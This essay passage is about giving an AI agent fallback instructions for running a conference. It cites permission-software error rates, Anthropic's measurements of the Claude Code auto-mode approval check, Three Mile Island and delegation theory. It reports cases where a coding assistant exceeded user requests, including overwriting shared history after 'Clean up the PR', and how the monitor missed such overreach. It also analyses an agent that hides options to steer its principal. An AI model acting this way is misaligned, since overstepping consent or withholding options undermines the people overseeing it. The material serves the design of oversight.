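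The organiser can check the agent's confidence against her log, but she won't learn much from one event. If the agent makes 20 confident matches in a row without a mistake, its error rate could still be nearly 14%. To rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, she would need 59 matches in a row without a mistake.

### How often software misjudges a match

Two developers of permission software have measured this kind of error. Yan's program sometimes mislabels what a tool can do. To see how much those errors matter, Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped, and it stopped 4% of the tools the rule didn't cover.

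Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the missed tools from 14% to 11% and raised needless prompts from 4% to 7%. It didn't help more because only 3 of 120 tools fell below the program's confidence threshold of 0.6. By the formula above, 0.6 is the right threshold if a misfire is 2.5 times as bad as a question, but a misfire of a rule against deleting things is far worse than that. Yan doesn't report what a higher threshold would have done.

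Asking the model the same question repeatedly reveals some of the uncertainty that its confidence scores miss. Yan had it label ten difficult tools and ten clear ones ten times each. Five of the difficult tools received different action labels across runs, while the labels for the clear ones never changed. Most of the unstable tools had lower confidence scores, but some still scored above the threshold. An organiser could similarly have two helpers judge separately whether an instruction applies, and ask her if they disagree. This would not catch a mistake that both helpers make.

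The other measurement concerns a check that decides whether a coding assistant's next action needs the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports tests of the check's first version on three sets of actions: 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff, 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what somebody asked for, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

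The check has two stages. A quick one leans towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick one has flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach let through | Artificial data leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage is worth having only if overreach is rare. It removes 8.1 needless blocks per hundred acceptable actions but lets through 10.4 more of every hundred overreaching ones. If a needless block does 5 units of harm and a missed overreaching action does 100, the stage is worth having when fewer than about one action in 27 is overreach. If a needless block does only 1 unit of harm, perhaps because the assistant quickly finds another way to do the job, overreach has to be rarer than about one action in 130.

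The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it accepted "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action. Both are misfires, because the check stretched real consent to cover something the user hadn't considered. Anthropic says it has tried rewording the check's instructions, but that every attempt so far has done more harm than good.

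The organiser's agent could make the same mistake if she says "clear out the old recordings" and it deletes the only copies. It helps if the agent checks whether her words cover the most damaging part of the action, rather than whether they concern the same subject.

The later results look somewhat better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its check had missed 11% of the dangerous commands that the company planted in testers' coding sessions. However, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the earlier 52 cases came from an assistant trying to be helpful, so the two figures don't show how much the check improved. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

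### Three Mile Island

The nuclear power industry has a longer record of facing unexpected events with prepared responses. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shut down after several water pumps failed. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure, as intended, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the valve's electric power was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

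According to the President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, the operators had learned to keep the cooling system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because this made the pressure hard to control and could damage equipment. They judged how full the system was by the water level in one tank, which was rising. So when emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, an operator soon switched one off and reduced the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

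The level was rising partly because steam from boiling water in the reactor was pushing the remaining water into the tank. The system was losing water, and the rule against overfilling made the loss worse. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the pumps on.

This misfire had serious consequences, and there were signs of it. In the operators' experience, the water level and pressure were consistent with each other, but that morning the level was high and the pressure low. A manager who arrived before 5 am said he had never seen that combination. For an important trigger, the organiser can name a second reading that should agree with the first. For example, if the agent's monitor shows a dark stream but viewers are still posting comments about the talk, the monitor is probably wrong and the agent shouldn't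 pay for a backup line.

A written procedure also listed a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak often kept the pipe at about that temperature, so the operators dismissed readings as high as 285°F. If a trigger often gives false alarms, people may ignore it when the alarm is real.

After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed how plants wrote their emergency procedures. Many procedures had been written for particular accidents, so operators first had to work out which one they were having. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* describes how the industry turned to procedures organised by symptoms, or by the functions that keep a reactor safe, such as removing heat from its core. The NRC's *Task HF4* states the aim as controlling a disturbance "without first having to diagnose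 the specific initiating event". Garman's list of alarm codes for Apollo 11 could also be used before anyone had diagnosed the cause.

Putting this into practice took years. The NRC's staff collected the approved post-accident requirements in one document in October 1980. *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737*, which the agency's licensing director, Eisenhut, later sent to plants, included further guidance on upgrading emergency procedures. Inspectors audited the results from 1984, and in 1986 the NRC warned that many plants didn't seem to be developing or introducing the new procedures properly. Early in 1988, it shifted its main focus from whether plants had followed their own plans for writing procedures to whether the procedures were technically sound and usable. It seems a plant could have the right kind of document without meeting that standard.

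The review of the new guidelines raised the concern that different accidents can produce the same symptoms. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied how much thinking the new procedures left to the operators, using training simulators at two plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant faced two emergencies, which gave 38 cases to analyse.

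In every scenario, the crews faced a problem that the procedures didn't fully cover. In one, a procedure contained the relevant advice, but the crew couldn't always reach it by following the steps from one procedure to the next. In another, a relief valve was leaking, much as at Three Mile Island, and the procedures didn't explain how to recognise the leak. Most crews found it anyway. In each scenario, though, at least one crew (about 10%) had trouble finding the source of the problem and responding to it.

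The crews lost the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor, then restored it. The rules then required them to return to the procedure they had been following before the loss, but some of its steps would have undone the repair. Most crews noticed the problem and skipped those steps.

The conference has simpler versions of this. Suppose the stream fails and the agent moves everything to the backup line. If the sheet also says "restart the router between sessions", and the backup line runs through that router, following the sheet will cut the stream again. After any repair, the agent should check the next few instructions before resuming them.

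Roth and colleagues found that procedures based on symptoms reduced the need for diagnosis without removing it. They chose difficult emergencies on purpose, so their results can't show how often the procedures would fall short in practice. The organiser can still use the approach by listing a few conditions that must hold: people are safe, the audience in the hall can hear, the stream is running and the next session can start. For each condition, she writes what the agent should do if it fails for an unknown reason.

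### Planning for what nobody can describe

Economists have asked whether a person can plan sensibly for events she can't describe. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps studied someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. A person who would pay extra for a longer menu acts as though she is unsure what she will want, even if she can't say what would change her mind.

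In Kreps's formula, a menu's value is the sum of what its best item would be worth in each possible future state. Suppose the organiser can hire fixed rows of seats, fixed circles, or movable chairs. She thinks rows and circles are equally likely to suit the day, but has no idea why either might.

| Seating | A day that suits rows | A day that suits circles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rows | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
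| Fixed circles | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Movable chairs | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Movable chairs are worth 3 points more than either fixed layout. She could work this out with only a rough idea of how her preferences might vary, without listing the events behind them. Kreps later suggested this as a way to think about unforeseen contingencies.

One difficulty was that different sets of states could explain the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) solved this by letting the items on a menu be lotteries. A person's choices between such menus then determine a single set of states. In principle, an observer could infer from the organiser's choices how many sorts of day she is allowing for, even though she has never named one.

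Someone in these models knows roughly how much she doesn't know. The Good–Turing estimate can help an organiser get closer to knowing this, but not fully in what Savage would call a large world. Binmore says that thinking about events a person hasn't properly explored may bring a sudden insight, "after which anything might happen".

The agent may know about possibilities that the principal has missed and may have reasons not to mention them. Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni analyse such an agent in *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (2024). Their agent knows better than the principal how well each option would work, and also knows of options that she has never heard of. It chooses which of these to mention before she decides what to allow.

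Suppose a sound contractor earns commission, and the organiser knows only about the microphones he describes. If he mentions a £50 set, a £300 set and a £900 set, she will probably forbid the £900 set and let him choose between the other two. If he hides the £300 set, restricting him becomes riskier for her, because forbidding the £900 set would leave only the £50 one, which might turn out to be useless in a big hall. She may therefore allow both, and he can choose the £900 set.

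An agent that only wants to help has no such motive, but the organiser can't always be sure that hers only wants to help. Before she approves a list of only extreme options, she can ask someone with nothing to gain whether anything is missing.

### Choosing a default

Some cases will match nothing on the sheet, so the organiser also needs to give the agent a default for them. The obvious options are to ask her, hold everything in a safe state, take the action that is easiest to reverse, or act on the stated purpose.

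Suppose the television crew, which the sheet doesn't mention, arrives during a talk and wants to film. The agent estimates an 80% chance that the organiser would agree. It can message her while she is on stage, ask the crew to wait in the foyer until her next break, let them set up at the back without filming, or let them film because she wants publicity. If she would have refused, filming loses 60, since a speaker may appear on television against their will.

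The first row of this table gives the estimated losses when the crew can stay all day. An interruption on stage is a loss of 5, and waiting for the answer adds 3. Holding the crew until the break is also a loss of 3, and the question adds 1. Setting up first is a loss of 1, the question adds 1, and moving the equipment out again adds 5 if she refuses. In the second row, the crew will leave unless it can film within five minutes, and its departure is a loss of 40 if she would have agreed.

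| | Ask now | Hold | Most reversible action | Act on the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crew can stay | 8 | 4 | **3** | 12 |
| The crew must film now or leave | 14 | 32 | 32 | **12** |

In the second row, asking has an expected loss of 14 because the organiser has only a one-in-four chance of replying within five minutes. The interruption adds 5, and three times in four the agent still has to act on the purpose, at an expected loss of 12. Like any question with a deadline, "Ask me" therefore needs a second default in case no reply comes.

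The first version of the automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, usually gives the assistant a reason when it blocks an action and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the assistant must stop and wait for a person. If it is running with nobody to ask, the session ends instead. That is acceptable for most programming jobs, but an agent that shut down halfway through a conference would leave the stream unattended.

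Holding in a safe state works only if a safe state exists and somebody maintains it. At Three Mile Island, the control rods stopped the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling. Waymo's cars waited at junctions where the traffic lights were out, which seemed safe, but some of them blocked other traffic. The organiser should say what "hold" means for each thing that could go wrong. If a speaker feels faint, for example, holding means stopping the talk.

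A reversible action keeps the organiser's options open, which people value in Kreps's model. Horvitz similarly recommends that a program in doubt do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message meant, it showed the user the whole week instead of guessing an appointment. But an action may be reversible only for a while. For example, the agent can move the crew's equipment before filming starts, but it can't recall the pictures after they are broadcast.

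Acting on the purpose is the only default that can produce a good response to a case nobody imagined, but it also depends the most on judgement. The crews who refused to undo their own repair were acting on the purpose of the procedure. The coding assistant was, in a sense, also acting on the purpose in many of Anthropic's 52 cases, when it did more than the user wanted to finish the job. The organiser should therefore combine this default with firm limits, such as the prepaid card.

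She should also say clearly when the agent may use it, because a vague permission may go unused when it matters. In one of Roth and colleagues' scenarios, a note allowed crews to start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most crews didn't realise the choice was theirs, and most waited until conditions reached a limit for which the procedure gave an explicit order.

A default for the conference could combine all four:

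> If nothing on this sheet fits, or if following it would defeat its purpose, protect people first. If the matter can wait until my next break, take a step you can undo and ask me during the break. If it can't wait, message me and say what you will do if I don't reply within five minutes. If even five minutes is too long, do what best serves the aims at the top of this sheet. Never publish or sign anything, or spend more than £40, under this instruction. Log each case as "not on the sheet".

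She can then count the gaps directly from the log. To find misfires, she also has to read the ordinary entries, or at least a random sample of them, because nothing else will draw her attention to the man at the door.

The organiser can test the default before the event. During the rehearsal, the colleague who chooses the faults can include one case that the sheet doesn't cover and another that resembles a listed case but needs a different response. For the second, he could play a speaker who is still talking at the scheduled end because he is directing people to the exits after a fire alarm. If the agent starts the closing music, the organiser still has time to rewrite the instruction.
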